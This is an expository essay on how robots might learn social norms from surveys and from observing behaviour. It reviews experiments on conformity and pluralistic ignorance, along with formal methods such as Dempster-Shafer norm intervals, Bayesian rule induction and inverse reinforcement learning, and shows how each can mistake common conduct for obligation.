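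People do not seem to treat conduct as wrong simply because it is rare. If they did, they would punish anyone who departed from the majority, even when the majority was behaving badly. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested this in two experiments, the first with 544 participants, using the prisoner's dilemma. Participants played against computer-controlled partners who cooperated in either 60% or 40% of the rounds, and could pay to reduce a partner's winnings. Participants who had cooperated punished defectors more when most partners cooperated, so frequency did affect punishment. But participants who had defected punished cooperators less when most partners defected than when most cooperated, which is the opposite of what enforcing conformity would predict. A majority of 60% is small, and paying to punish someone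 is not the same as judging them, but the results suggest that people tolerate selfishness more when it is common, without coming to treat it as a duty.

Young children mix the common with the right more than adults do. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, introduced children to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and described what each group does. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, summarise the typical finding of such studies. When told that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most children between 3 and 12 say that it is "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries, even though nobody has mentioned a rule and the berries harm no one. Younger children are especially likely to say this.

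Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds can infer a rule from a single act. The children saw an adult do something once, with no sign that it had to be done that way, and some protested when a puppet then did it differently. The adults in Endress and Ahmed's experiment were more cautious. When one person had performed an act ten times, they judged in only 45% of cases that the locals in general were likely to do the same. Adults who answer robot norm surveys are therefore unlikely to turn one person's oddity into a rule, but they may do so with a habit that many people share.

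### From right to common

When asked what people do, respondents also infer how common an act is from how good it is. In Endress and Ahmed's stories, 75% of judgments about good acts were that others in the city were likely to perform them, compared with 58% for neutral acts and 40% for bad ones, although Noah had seen each kind equally often. The researchers read this as optimism about human nature. But part of the gap may reflect ordinary knowledge, since the stories used different acts and some may really be rarer than others.

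The word "normal" is especially likely to mislead. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of things such as the hours of television someone watches in a day. The amounts that people called normal tended to lie between the average and the ideal, as though the word meant partly what people do and partly what they should do. If people think the average person watches four hours a day and ought to watch two, for example, they may call three hours normal. Language models blend what people do with what they should do in a similar way, as a later section describes.

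This finding is about how people use the word "normal" and does not show that they are confused about the facts. They gave different amounts for the average and the ideal, so they can tell the two apart when a question names one or the other. Problems arise when a question names neither, such as whether it would be normal to vacuum while guests are in the room. The answers might reflect what respondents think is common, what they think is right, or both, and averaging over more respondents would not separate the two.

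### Bias or reasonable inference

Andreas Olsson, who led the research on the public goods game, told Karolinska Institutet that inferring that something is right because it is common rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values". He is right that no statement about what people do entails what they should do. But respondents who estimate what other people approve of are inferring those people's opinions, not a moral value, and common conduct is good evidence of those opinions.

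Suppose that 60% of the acts an office approves of are common there, but only 10% of the acts it disapproves of are. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because disapproval discourages people. Suppose also that a newcomer thinks the office is equally likely to approve or disapprove of some act. If the newcomer learns that the act is common, the odds of approval become 60 to 10, or 6 to 1. If the act is rare, the odds are 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1, against approval. Commonness is the stronger evidence because many harmless acts are also rare. Endress and Ahmed mention two acts that are unusual at the dinner table, picking one's nose and singing an aria from *Don Giovanni*, and only nose-picking is forbidden.

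The same asymmetry appears in Deutchman and colleagues' results, where "80% do it" raised estimates of approval far more than "20% do it" lowered them. A sensible reasoner would respond this way, but the result doesn't prove good reasoning, because the acts were negative and participants probably gave them low approval ratings from the start, which left little room for them to fall.

Endress and Ahmed also offer a formal argument that it is reasonable to count people and not sightings. They compare two hypotheses about an act that an observer has seen *T* different people perform. Either it is typical of the group, so that any member performs it with probability *α*, or the people observed are exceptions and ordinary members perform it with a lower probability *β*. If *ε* is the share of exceptions in the group, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by the ratio

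Λ = 1 / [(1 − *ε*)*β*/*α* + *ε*]^*T*

With *β* half of *α* and one person in ten an exception, the ratio is about 1.8 after one person and nearly 400 after ten. Seeing the same person ten times leaves it at about 1.8 because, in the model, each person behaves consistently. Participants' estimates of how common an act was fit this pattern. But the formula has no term for approval, so it cannot justify inferring that a typical act is acceptable. That inference needs something like the invented office figures, and these experiments did not measure the real ones.

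Partington and colleagues give the most developed defence of the view that people learn norms rationally. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule". Participants had to work out whether the rule applied only to that group or to both.

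The researchers varied the size of the group that the four offenders came from. If offenders were drawn at random from everyone the rule covers, four in a row from a small minority would be unlikely under a rule for the whole island. The probability of the evidence under each rule is proportional to (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the share of the population that the rule covers and *n* is the number of offenders. With a 20% minority, the evidence is (1/0.2)⁴ = 625 times as probable under a rule for that group alone as under a rule for everyone. With an 80% majority, it is only 2.4 times as probable.

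| Share of the island in the offenders' group | Predicted rate of extending the rule to the other group | Adults' actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Adults moved in the predicted direction but extended the rule far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior leaning towards rules that apply to everyone. But no single strength of leaning fits all the figures. To match the adults, the model would need starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a general rule when the minority was 20%, but only about 2 to 1 when the majority was 80%. People seem to have adjusted to the evidence in the right direction but by much too little, or some of them were guessing. In a second study, with 120 children, those aged 7 and 8 also adjusted to the size of the group, while 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule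 to everyone in either condition.

The experiment shows how people work out whom a rule covers. It doesn't test whether they would infer a rule from ribbon-wearing alone, which is the question that matters for a survey. Participants already knew there was a rule because the video labelled the violations, and ribbons were equally common in both groups throughout. Partington and colleagues distinguish their work from research on how descriptive norms acquire prescriptive force. The experiment supports the rational view only indirectly, by showing that people can learn norms from statistical evidence. It does offer survey designers some encouragement, because it suggests that people who are told plainly that a rule exists can accept that many others break it. Between 83% and 92% of the time, adults judged that a further ribbon-wearer from the offenders' group was breaking the rule, although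 a third of that group wore ribbons.

Whether respondents who mix the common with the right are biased or making a reasonable inference depends partly on which question they are answering. It is reasonable to infer other people's approval from their conduct, but harder to defend changing one's own moral view for the same reason. The evidence for the first is also much stronger. Even a reasonable inference is a problem for a designer who asks both what others do and what others approve of, because respondents who work out the second from the first are reporting the same observation twice. The inference also fails where the designer most needs help. People can often leave a mug in the sink while disapproving of it, because doing so saves effort and nobody is watching.

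### When everyone makes the same mistake

Everyone in an office sees the same sink, so respondents' errors don't cancel out. Deutchman and colleagues' figures suggest that each person who learns that an act is common raises their estimate of others' approval but keeps their own opinion. If all of them privately disapprove, each will come to think that their disapproval is unusual. This is pluralistic ignorance, as with the Oregon landlords described earlier, and here ordinary inference is enough to produce it.

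In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked Princeton University students how comfortable they were with the drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students typically said that they were less comfortable than the average student. This cannot be true of students on average, so they were collectively wrong. They saw each other drinking at parties without seeing each other's doubts. Over the course of a term, male students' own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, although female students' did not.

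If a survey had asked these students whether others approved of campus drinking, most would have said yes. Designers of norm surveys tend to treat high agreement as evidence of a real norm, but here it would show only that the students had seen the same behavior at parties. Surveying more students would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that researchers have not distinguished pluralistic ignorance clearly enough from preference falsification, in which people hide their real views because they expect to suffer for voicing them. The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why support for the communist governments of Eastern Europe suddenly collapsed. People had been pretending to support them, and stopped once they saw how many others had been pretending too. Ross and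 Wang use "pluralistic ignorance" in an older sense, to mean mistaken beliefs about what others do, and note that change is usually slow in such cases. By 2018, binge drinking among American students had gradually declined, along with students' estimates of how common it was, but those estimates were still inaccurate.

In surveys, preference falsification distorts what people say about their own views, and a credible promise of anonymity should reduce it. Pluralistic ignorance distorts what they say about other people's views, and anonymity doesn't reduce it because respondents are already answering honestly. The two problems often reinforce each other, since people who hide their opinions out of fear make it harder for everyone else to estimate what others think.

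### Which errors to expect

The experiments are a better guide to the direction of a survey's errors than to their size. Deutchman and colleagues gave participants a percentage just before asking for their ratings, whereas respondents to a robot norm survey have only their memories of places like libraries and kitchens. None of the experiments used the "allowed" and "supposed to" questions from Malle's group. Those questions don't specify whose view is wanted, so answers could shift as much as estimates of others' approval did, or as little as people's own moral views did.

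The largest error to expect is that surveys will overstate approval of things people often do but privately object to. This should be worst for conventions, which make up much of what robot norm surveys ask about, since designers want to know where a robot may talk, stand or clean. In Deutchman and colleagues' studies, the effect of frequency on estimated approval was about 6 points larger for conventional acts, such as talking in a library, than for harmful ones, such as stealing a coworker's lunch. Fairness fell in between, and matters of taste, such as wearing socks with sandals, did not differ significantly from the other kinds. The overall effect was much larger, at 24 to 30 points, and learning that a harmful act was common still raised estimates of how far others approved of it, although it didn't raise participants' own opinion of the act.

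For rare acts, the expected error is smaller and in the opposite direction. Respondents may slightly underrate how acceptable a harmless but rare act is, which would make a robot that relied on their answers too cautious. Answers to questions about frequency are likely to overstate good conduct. People who think that everyone ought to wash their mug will probably overestimate how many do, and a robot that relied on their estimates would expect fewer dirty mugs than there are.

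Questions about the respondent's own view are safest for acts on which people have firm opinions, and few people have firm opinions about robots. The results for neutral acts suggest that if household robots become common, people will find the robots' behaviour more acceptable partly because they see it often. The robots will have learned some of that behaviour from earlier surveys, so a new survey would appear to confirm the old ones.

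## How answers become norms inside the robot

A robot cannot plan with a survey's long list of yes and no answers, so someone has to decide what to store about each norm and how to compute it from those answers. These decisions can mix up common behaviour and obligation even if every respondent kept the two apart.

### Five parts of a norm

In 2020 Malle and colleagues condensed their definition of a norm into a formula with five parts:

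N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

The line at a coffee shop shows what each part means.

- S is the community, here the shop's customers.
- C is the context, here waiting to order.
- A is the action, joining the end of the line.
- D is the deontic operator, which marks the action as prescribed or prohibited. Its subscript f is the force of the demand. One option that the researchers mention is a single scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription.
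- P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually obeys.

D_f represents the injunctive norm and P represents how far people follow it, so in principle the formula represents the two separately. Either value can be an interval if the robot is unsure of it.

P is hard to fill in because "prevalence" has several meanings. As noted earlier, the experiments report agreement rates as prevalence, including the figures of 94% to 21% for the eight most-named norms. The 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues adds two meanings. It uses "prevalence parameter" for a person's belief about how widespread a norm is, and it mentions a proposal to treat prevalence as the uncertainty around an estimate of demand. The table applies all four meanings to washing mugs in the office kitchen, with invented numbers.

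| What "prevalence" refers to | Value for "wash your mug" |
|---|---|
| The share of people who follow the rule (compliance rate) | 20% |
| The share of respondents who name or affirm the rule (agreement rate) | 95% |
| What one person believes about how many follow it (empirical expectation) | "About half" |
| How precisely the robot has estimated the demand | Demand between 0.6 and 0.7 |

Storing the agreement rate as P would make a robot expect too many clean mugs. The opposite mistake is worse, because a robot that treats the compliance rate as the agreement rate will conclude that four in five people see nothing wrong with a dirty mug.

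Agreement also depends on how researchers ask, which is why far more people accepted using computers in a library when asked yes or no than had listed it unprompted. The question format doesn't change how people behave in libraries. The figure of 21% means only that about one in five respondents thought to name that norm. For permissions, it is unclear what compliance would mean, since nobody can obey a permission to use a computer.

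### What the robot keeps

Malle and colleagues leave out P when they describe the norm base that the robot would consult. They picture a cube with contexts along one edge, actions along another and deontic operators along the third. Each filled cell links an action to a context with a certain force, and the robot treats any action without a filled cell in a context as irrelevant there. They also leave out the community, presumably because each robot serves only one.

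Leaving out P is defensible because what a robot ought to do depends mainly on what people demand. Without P, the robot does not delete the washing-up rule when people stop washing up. But it also has no record of how people are likely to behave, and it cannot check whether enough people comply, as the definition requires.

This also makes the robot's choice of plan depend on f. In the proposed planner, the robot incurs a penalty for each norm it violates and looks for the plan with the lowest total. Efficiency is also a norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3, so the robot can weigh speed against politeness on one scale. The researchers suggest that below some threshold, such as 0.5, the robot might have to consult a supervisor before trading one norm off against another.

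The yes-or-no surveys do not measure f. Nearly everyone would agree that a customer should greet the barista and should pay, but people insist on payment far more strongly. If a designer used agreement rates for f, both norms would get about 0.95, and a robot in a hurry might skip paying as readily as it would skip the greeting. Malle and colleagues propose a better source for future surveys, a graded vocabulary that runs from "suggested" to "required". They also want human teachers to correct the robot in a learning game, for instance by telling it that announcing itself matters more than entering a patient's room quickly. These corrections would convey how strongly people demand each behavior, provided that the teachers do not infer this from what they usually see.

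An agreement rate can also be mistaken for a demand value, because both cover the same range. The 2019 paper's demand scale runs from 0 for prohibited to 1 for prescribed, with 0.5 for optional. Suppose that half of an office thinks washing up is a duty and the other half thinks it isn't. If their 50% agreement were entered on this scale, the robot would treat washing up as optional, even though half of the office thinks it is a duty.

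### Turning answers into intervals

One program turns survey answers into stored norms. Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval that shows how well the evidence supports it. In their example, the norm that reading is permitted in a library has the interval [0.8, 0.95], and the norm that talking is forbidden there has [0.3, 0.6]. The second interval is wider because there is little evidence, and closer to the middle because that evidence conflicts.

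The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers, but Dempster-Shafer theory allows some of the weight to stay uncommitted. Suppose a robot's evidence puts 0.6 on "allowed" and 0.1 on "not allowed", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The belief in "allowed" is the weight that definitely supports it, 0.6. The plausibility of "allowed" is the weight that does not contradict it, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. These are the lower and upper bounds of the interval [0.6, 0.9]. A robot that has no evidence has the interval [0, 1].

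Each respondent supplies an endorsement for each norm, coded 1 for yes, 0 for no and a third symbol for unknown. The algorithm goes through the respondents one at a time and updates both bounds:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new answer

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the new answer

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and set how much the robot relies on what it has already learned compared with what it has just heard. The full algorithm works with whole combinations of answers, so it can also represent links between norms, such as between forbidding talking and forbidding yelling. For a single norm with definite answers, a simplified version is enough, in which a yes contributes 1 to both lines and a no contributes 0.

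Suppose p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, and a robot is learning whether people may leave mugs in the office sink. The first yes changes the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. After four yeses it is [0.34, 1], and if the fifth answer is no, it becomes [0.31, 0.90]. The table shows the interval after 30 answers.

| Thirty answers | Final interval |
|---|---|
| All yes | [0.96, 1.00] |
| Every fifth answer no, ending on a no | [0.72, 0.77] |
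| The same numbers, with each no at the start of its group of five | [0.80, 0.85] |

The last two rows contain the same 24 yeses and six noes, but recent answers count for more, so the order alone moves the interval by 0.08. Sarathy and colleagues list the ability to handle order effects as an advantage, and it could be one if norms are changing. When survey respondents arrive in a random order, giving recent answers more weight only adds noise. The researchers also ran their data repeatedly in random orders, and the estimates were close to those of the single runs.

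The researchers tested the algorithm on answers from 30 participants about a library and a jogging path. The two scenes shared four of their six actions, including running, which people allowed on the path but not in the library. The intervals converged towards the share of participants who had said yes in each scene. So the algorithm can keep contexts separate, and it recovers an agreement rate.

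### When an act counts as an answer

The same format can hold observed behavior as well as survey answers. Sarathy and colleagues write that a robot seeing a student read could treat this as the student's endorsement of the norm that reading is permitted, and code it as 1. This is fairly safe for a permission, because most people who read in a library do think it is allowed. A companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, gives a riskier example, in which the robot may count a person being quiet as endorsing an obligation to be quiet. People can be quiet without believing they have to be, for instance when they are asleep.

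The robot could learn a norm about leaving mugs in the sink in two different offices. In the first, it asks 30 people whether they are allowed to do it, and every fifth person says no. In the second, it watches 30 people finish their coffee and codes each mug left in the sink as a yes and each washed mug as a no, and every fifth person washes up. The robot stores the same interval, [0.72, 0.77], in both offices, and can't tell from the interval which office it is in. Most people in the first office say that leaving a mug is all right, but everyone in the second may disapprove of it, including those who do it.

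The format gives every source its own reliability weight, but trusting acts less than answers only slows the error. If the robot gives each observed act a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it needs about ten times as many observations, and after 300 of them the interval is [0.76, 0.81]. A household robot could collect that many in a few weeks. The designer also needs to record what each piece of evidence shows, not just how much it counts. The data format keeps the source of each endorsement, so a robot could maintain one interval for acts and another for answers, but the algorithm merges them.

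The published tests could not have revealed this problem, because they included no real acts and so could not show whether acts and answers would have led to different norms. Sarathy and colleagues describe two simulated agents that learn by watching people in a library and a boardroom, but the data are again survey answers about what is permitted, with each respondent's yes counted as an observed act.

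The results show what happens when evidence from two sources is mixed. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the boardroom door and counted what it observed there as evidence about both rooms. In the survey, 42% of people allowed talking in the library and everyone allowed it in the boardroom.

| Is talking permitted? | Survey | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
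| Library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |

Agent 2 had more data for each room, so its intervals were narrower, but neither interval contains the survey figure. Mixing people's acts with their answers would probably have a similar effect, making the robot more confident in a number that describes neither.

The width of an interval shows how much evidence the robot has, not how far people disagree. All ten of the intervals that Agent 1 learned from data are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, including those for reading in the library, which everyone allowed, and for talking there, on which people were split. In the simplified version, this is because each definite answer shrinks the width by the same factor, whatever the answer is. A robot that took [0.27, 0.64] as a sign that it needed to ask more people would find them still divided.

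### Can compliance stand in for demand?

If demand is hard to measure, a designer may be tempted to estimate it from compliance, which a robot can partly observe. In 2019 Malle and colleagues acknowledged that the exact relationship was unknown but suggested, as a first approximation, treating demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of a violation's consequences. They also said a robot should estimate demand from how forcefully people state it, how harshly they react to violations, and how consistently they comply. They included compliance because people tend to follow stronger norms more consistently.

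The approximation is hard to refute, because the "other factors" can account for almost any result. But if the weight on prevalence is positive and the other factors are equal, it implies that more common acts are more strongly demanded. Taking milk in coffee would then be somewhat obligatory simply because many people do it. The researchers' own definition excludes this, so the formula can only apply to something already known to be a norm, which is what a robot would need to find out.

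A survey of uncivil behaviour offers a partial test, because it measured frequency and wrongness separately. Brauer and Chaurand (2009), in *Descriptive norms, prescriptive norms, and social control*, gave 1,048 people in eight countries a list of 46 acts, from blowing one's nose loudly to stealing a magazine from a bookshop. Respondents imagined seeing an unknown young man do each one and answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 9:

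- how deviant the act was, meaning how far it went against the norms of society;
- how common it was in their country;
- how likely they were to express disapproval to him.

The researchers expected common acts to seem less deviant, which would give the linear approximation some support. They also expected frequency to affect disapproval only by changing how deviant an act seemed. In all eight countries, deviance was the main determinant of whether respondents would object.

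A robot can therefore predict which acts will annoy people much better by asking how wrong each act is than by counting how often it happens. Malle and colleagues cite the same study for the link between deviance and disapproval, and treat deviance as a proxy for demand. The study is also a reason to measure demand directly and leave prevalence out of the estimate.

The test has limits. Every act on the list was bad, so the study cannot show how compliance relates to demand for prescriptions such as helping someone who has fallen. More than 70% of the respondents were students. They also rated how often they saw a violation, which is different from a compliance rate. If one passenger on every bus of 50 shouts into a phone, 98% of passengers comply, but a regular commuter could truthfully say that loud calls are very common.

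In an earlier experiment that Brauer and Chaurand cite, predicted reactions to a stranger closely matched real reactions across different acts, with a correlation of 0.84. But real reactions are an uneven guide to demand. In other studies they describe, 79% of residents objected when someone littered in the entrance hall of their building, while 40% of witnesses objected when someone threw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a small park. The researchers attribute such gaps to how personally involved bystanders feel. A robot that learned demand only from rebukes might therefore treat littering in a park as about half as serious as littering in an entrance hall.

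### Learning from what people say

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, tries to infer what a population believes people ought to do from what its members say about it, without using acts as evidence. Sentences such as "you should help others" count as evidence of the speaker's belief, though the robot has to allow for insincerity.

In Olson's example, a visitor comes to an island whose inhabitants are called Flarps. Karli, a friend who has moved there, whispers in the library that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". Later a barista named Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor judges Karli 90% reliable, because she could speak freely, and Demarcus only 30%.

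Karli's remark could mean that shoes are optional or that they are forbidden. Dempster-Shafer theory handles this ambiguity well because it lets Olson put 0.9 on "optional or forbidden" without dividing it between the two. The remaining 0.1 is left undecided. For Demarcus's outburst, the weight is 0.3 on "obligatory", with 0.7 left undecided. The visitor combines the two statements by multiplying their weights.

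| | Karli: not obligatory (0.9) | Karli: undecided (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus: undecided (0.7) | Not obligatory: 0.63 | Undecided: 0.07 |

The contradiction cannot be true, so the visitor discards it and divides the remaining weights by 0.73 so that they add up to 1 again. "Not obligatory" then has a belief of 0.86 and a plausibility of 0.96. Olson counts a norm as believed by the population if the midpoint of these two is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.91, so the visitor can conclude that shoes are not required.

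This fixes several problems. The robot no longer treats an abandoned mug as evidence that people approve of abandoning mugs. Olson doesn't use behaviour even to check whether people are sincere, since Demarcus might believe that shoes are obligatory and never wear any. The order of the statements makes no difference, and hearing the same statement again adds nothing. Some doubt always remains about each speaker, so no one person can overrule everybody else. The method also gives designers a way to handle people who hide their views out of fear, at least if the robot can tell when they are afraid.

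That condition is hard to meet. Olson proposes that hearers estimate a speaker's honesty by asking how often they themselves would be truthful in the same position. A robot has no experience of being scolded by a boss, and Olson acknowledges that artificial agents cannot yet make this estimate. The implementation gives every speaker a reliability of 0.9. If Demarcus also gets that value, belief in "obligatory" and "not obligatory" both come out at 0.47, so the visitor learns nothing about whether the action is obligatory.

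Reliability also covers only insincerity, but honest speakers can be wrong about what they report. Olson's inference assumes that "a belief of an agent is a belief of their group", and so treats each statement as the speaker's personal normative belief. But Karli is a newcomer tipping off a visitor, so her remark is more naturally read as a normative expectation, a belief about what the islanders accept. She may have formed it by noticing bare feet. Answers to the survey question "Are you allowed to do this here?" are ambiguous in the same way, even when they are treated as testimony.

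Honest errors do the most harm when speakers share them, because the rule for combining evidence assumes independent sources. If ten people give the same answer, the rule produces a belief of 0.97, even when each person counts for as little as Demarcus. But if the same boss is watching all ten, or all ten drew their conclusion from the same full sink, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

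The method also hides disagreement. Suppose that six colleagues say washing up is obligatory, four say it is optional, and the robot gives each a reliability of 0.9. The combined belief that the office considers it obligatory is 0.99. A split of 501 to 499 would give the same result, because only the difference of two matters. The arithmetic suits a question with one true answer and several fallible witnesses, such as whether a traffic light was red. When an office is really divided, the algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues gives a better picture, since its interval would settle at around 0.6. Olson's categories also have no degrees, so a belief of 0.99 in "obligatory" could describe a duty that people hardly care about.

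Olson does not want a robot to adopt everything it learns this way. If a robot gets its norms only from other people, it has correct ones by luck, because worse teachers could have taught it the opposite by the same method. Olson's example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users and went offline within a day. To prevent this, Olson gives the robot a short list of moral axioms, seven in the implementation, including rules against harming, lying and breaking agreements. The robot first tries to derive a verdict from these axioms, and follows the population's belief only if it finds none. This assumes, as Olson says, that some moral norms are true whatever anyone believes. It also assumes that the designer has picked the right ones.

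To test this, Olson constructed an "Inverted World" of 109 situations in which people call every transgression a duty, saying, for example, "You should hit people." The axiom against harm is meant to block that rule. But 75 of the situations concern conventions, such as eating with one's fingers, which the axioms are not meant to cover. In those situations, the robot is designed to accept whatever the population appears to believe. Mugs in a sink are also a matter of convention, so the axioms would not stop a robot from learning the wrong rule in the office kitchen.

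## What behaviour can and cannot show about obligation

Olson leaves behaviour out of the evidence because people often act against what they think is right. But a robot that ignores behaviour misses things that no survey is likely to cover. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a new employee in a care home who has to find out on the first day where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, and a survey designer who had never visited the home would probably not think to ask about them. Watching people also gives a robot a compliance rate, which it can't get from questions about what is allowed. In 2019 Malle and colleagues suggested that designers supply a rough estimate of how many people follow each norm, which the robot would then update by watching people and asking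 them.

They also describe two limits on what watching can show. First, people who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to see. A robot in a library may never see anyone shout or knit, but the library forbids only shouting. *The Rules We Live By* makes the same point about rules such as not staring at strangers. Observers cannot tell whether a prohibition explains why nobody does something unless they know what people believe and expect. Second, people may do a common thing simply because they want to.

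### Queuing for ice cream and eating it

Malle and colleagues illustrate the second limit with a hot day at the beach. Many people stand in line at the ice cream stand and many eat ice cream, but only standing in line follows a norm. They list several cues that could help a robot tell the difference. The last column of the table gives cases where each cue would mislead the robot.

| Cue | Waiting in line | Eating the ice cream | Where the cue misleads |
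|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Everyone does it in much the same way | People do it in different ways | Everyone walks upright, but only because of anatomy |
| Cost to the person | Customers would rather order at once | People enjoy it | Drivers wait in traffic jams because they have no choice |
| Benefit to others | Those who came earlier get served earlier | Nobody else gains | A generous gift helps someone without being a duty |
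| Disapproval of violators | People scold someone who cuts in | Nobody minds if someone goes without | Bystanders who disapprove often keep quiet |

Disapproval is the most direct of these cues, but it requires a violation and somebody willing to object. Malle and colleagues point out that people express disapproval less often in societies where most people comply, which is where one would most like to train a robot. Praise can't replace it, because people don't get praised for ordinary compliance, such as standing in line. What people give up to comply is a useful cue even when everyone complies, as long as the robot knows what they would rather be doing.

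These cues work fairly well in the office kitchen. Leaving a mug in the sink saves effort and helps nobody else, so a robot would have no reason to think it is a duty, however many people do it. The few who wash their mugs go to some trouble and their colleagues benefit, which suggests they might be following a norm, though they could also just like a tidy kitchen.

### Inferring a norm from what people give up

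In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that no algorithm could yet compare what people did with what they gave up by doing it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe one that does something close to this. Their learner assumes that the agents around it have their own desires but all follow the same set of norms. When an agent passes up something it would be expected to want, the learner becomes more confident in any norm that would explain this. For each possible norm, it applies Bayes' rule:

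new belief in the norm ∝ probability of the act if the norm holds × old belief in the norm

The learner calculates the probability of an act from *Q*, the act's value to the agent minus a penalty if it would break the norm. The probability is proportional to e^*Q*, so agents usually choose what is best for them but sometimes don't.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that going straight to the front at the ice cream stand is worth 2 points more to a customer than waiting, and that a customer who breaks a norm loses 4 points. Without a norm, the customer waits with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. With a norm, waiting is worth 2 points more than going to the front, and the probability rises to 88%. Each customer who waits therefore multiplies the odds that there is a norm by about 7.4. The table is for a robot that starts out thinking each norm is only 5% likely.

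| What the robot sees, and what it assumes | Probability without a norm | Probability with a norm | Belief after 3 people | Belief after 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in line, assuming people would rather not | 12% | 88% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Eating ice cream, assuming people like it | 88% | 99.8% | 7% | 15% |
| Eating ice cream, assuming people are indifferent to it | 50% | 98% | 28% | 98% |

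The method separates the two behaviours as long as the robot knows that people like ice cream. In the last row, the robot doesn't know this, and after watching ten people it is almost certain that beachgoers have a duty to eat ice cream. It helps to watch people who want different things. Customers happily chatting with friends may not mind waiting, so their waiting is little evidence of a norm. But if hurried customers wait as well, a shared rule becomes the better explanation.

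Oldenburg and Tan tested their learner in a simulated world with apple trees and a river that slowly gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One norm prohibited taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The learner watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, the share of accepted norms that were real fell to 6%.

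Some of these mistakes were minor, such as accepting a second version of a real rule with a different threshold for dirt. Others came from what the agents happened to do. The agents cleaned the river before it got more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and inferred that moving was forbidden then. The learner also missed a real rule. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to do it, and the learner often inferred that this duty didn't exist.

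The simulation also qualifies the claim that obeyed prohibitions leave no visible evidence. In another experiment, new agents replaced old ones over time. The group passed on a prohibition against picking too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but it did not reliably pass on its obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. One reason is that the obligations applied only to certain roles, so each newcomer had fewer agents to learn from. But the prohibition was also easy to notice, because the learners knew that agents want apples and could see them leaving some on the trees. A robot in a library does not know how many visitors would like to shout, so their silence is weaker evidence of a prohibition.

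### One reward for everything

A more common way to learn from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what rewards people are pursuing from what they do. In its basic form, it does not represent norms separately from rewards. It could infer that customers at the ice cream stand find standing in line rewarding, and a robot that learned this reward might join lines even when it had nothing to buy. Malle and colleagues note that the method cannot distinguish acts that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community. It also works poorly for norms that apply only to some people. A robot watching a classroom would infer that the teacher is breaking the rules, because the teacher behaves differently from all the students.

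More data of the same kind would not solve this. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that many different rewards can account for the same behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything. They add structure similar to Oldenburg and Tan's, using a program that sorts people into groups with different preferences and looks for restrictions that all the groups share, much as cautious and aggressive drivers must obey the same speed limit.

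The program was tested on 20 routes across a small grid. Half were taken by simulated travellers who liked grass and half by travellers who liked rocks. Neither kind could enter water. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some dry squares that no traveller had visited. A kitchen robot could likewise mark a cupboard as off limits because nobody has opened it.

The program detects social norms poorly for two reasons. It checks only places that nobody has visited, so if a single customer in the data had cut in line, it could not detect the rule against cutting in. It also does not distinguish a rule from a physical obstacle. The travellers avoided the water because they could not enter it, and nobody would have disapproved if they had.

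Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that observing agents in different groups makes it possible to distinguish what they want for themselves from how much they care about others. This could stop a robot from mistaking kindness for self-interest, but someone who holds a door open out of kindness may not think people are obliged to do so.

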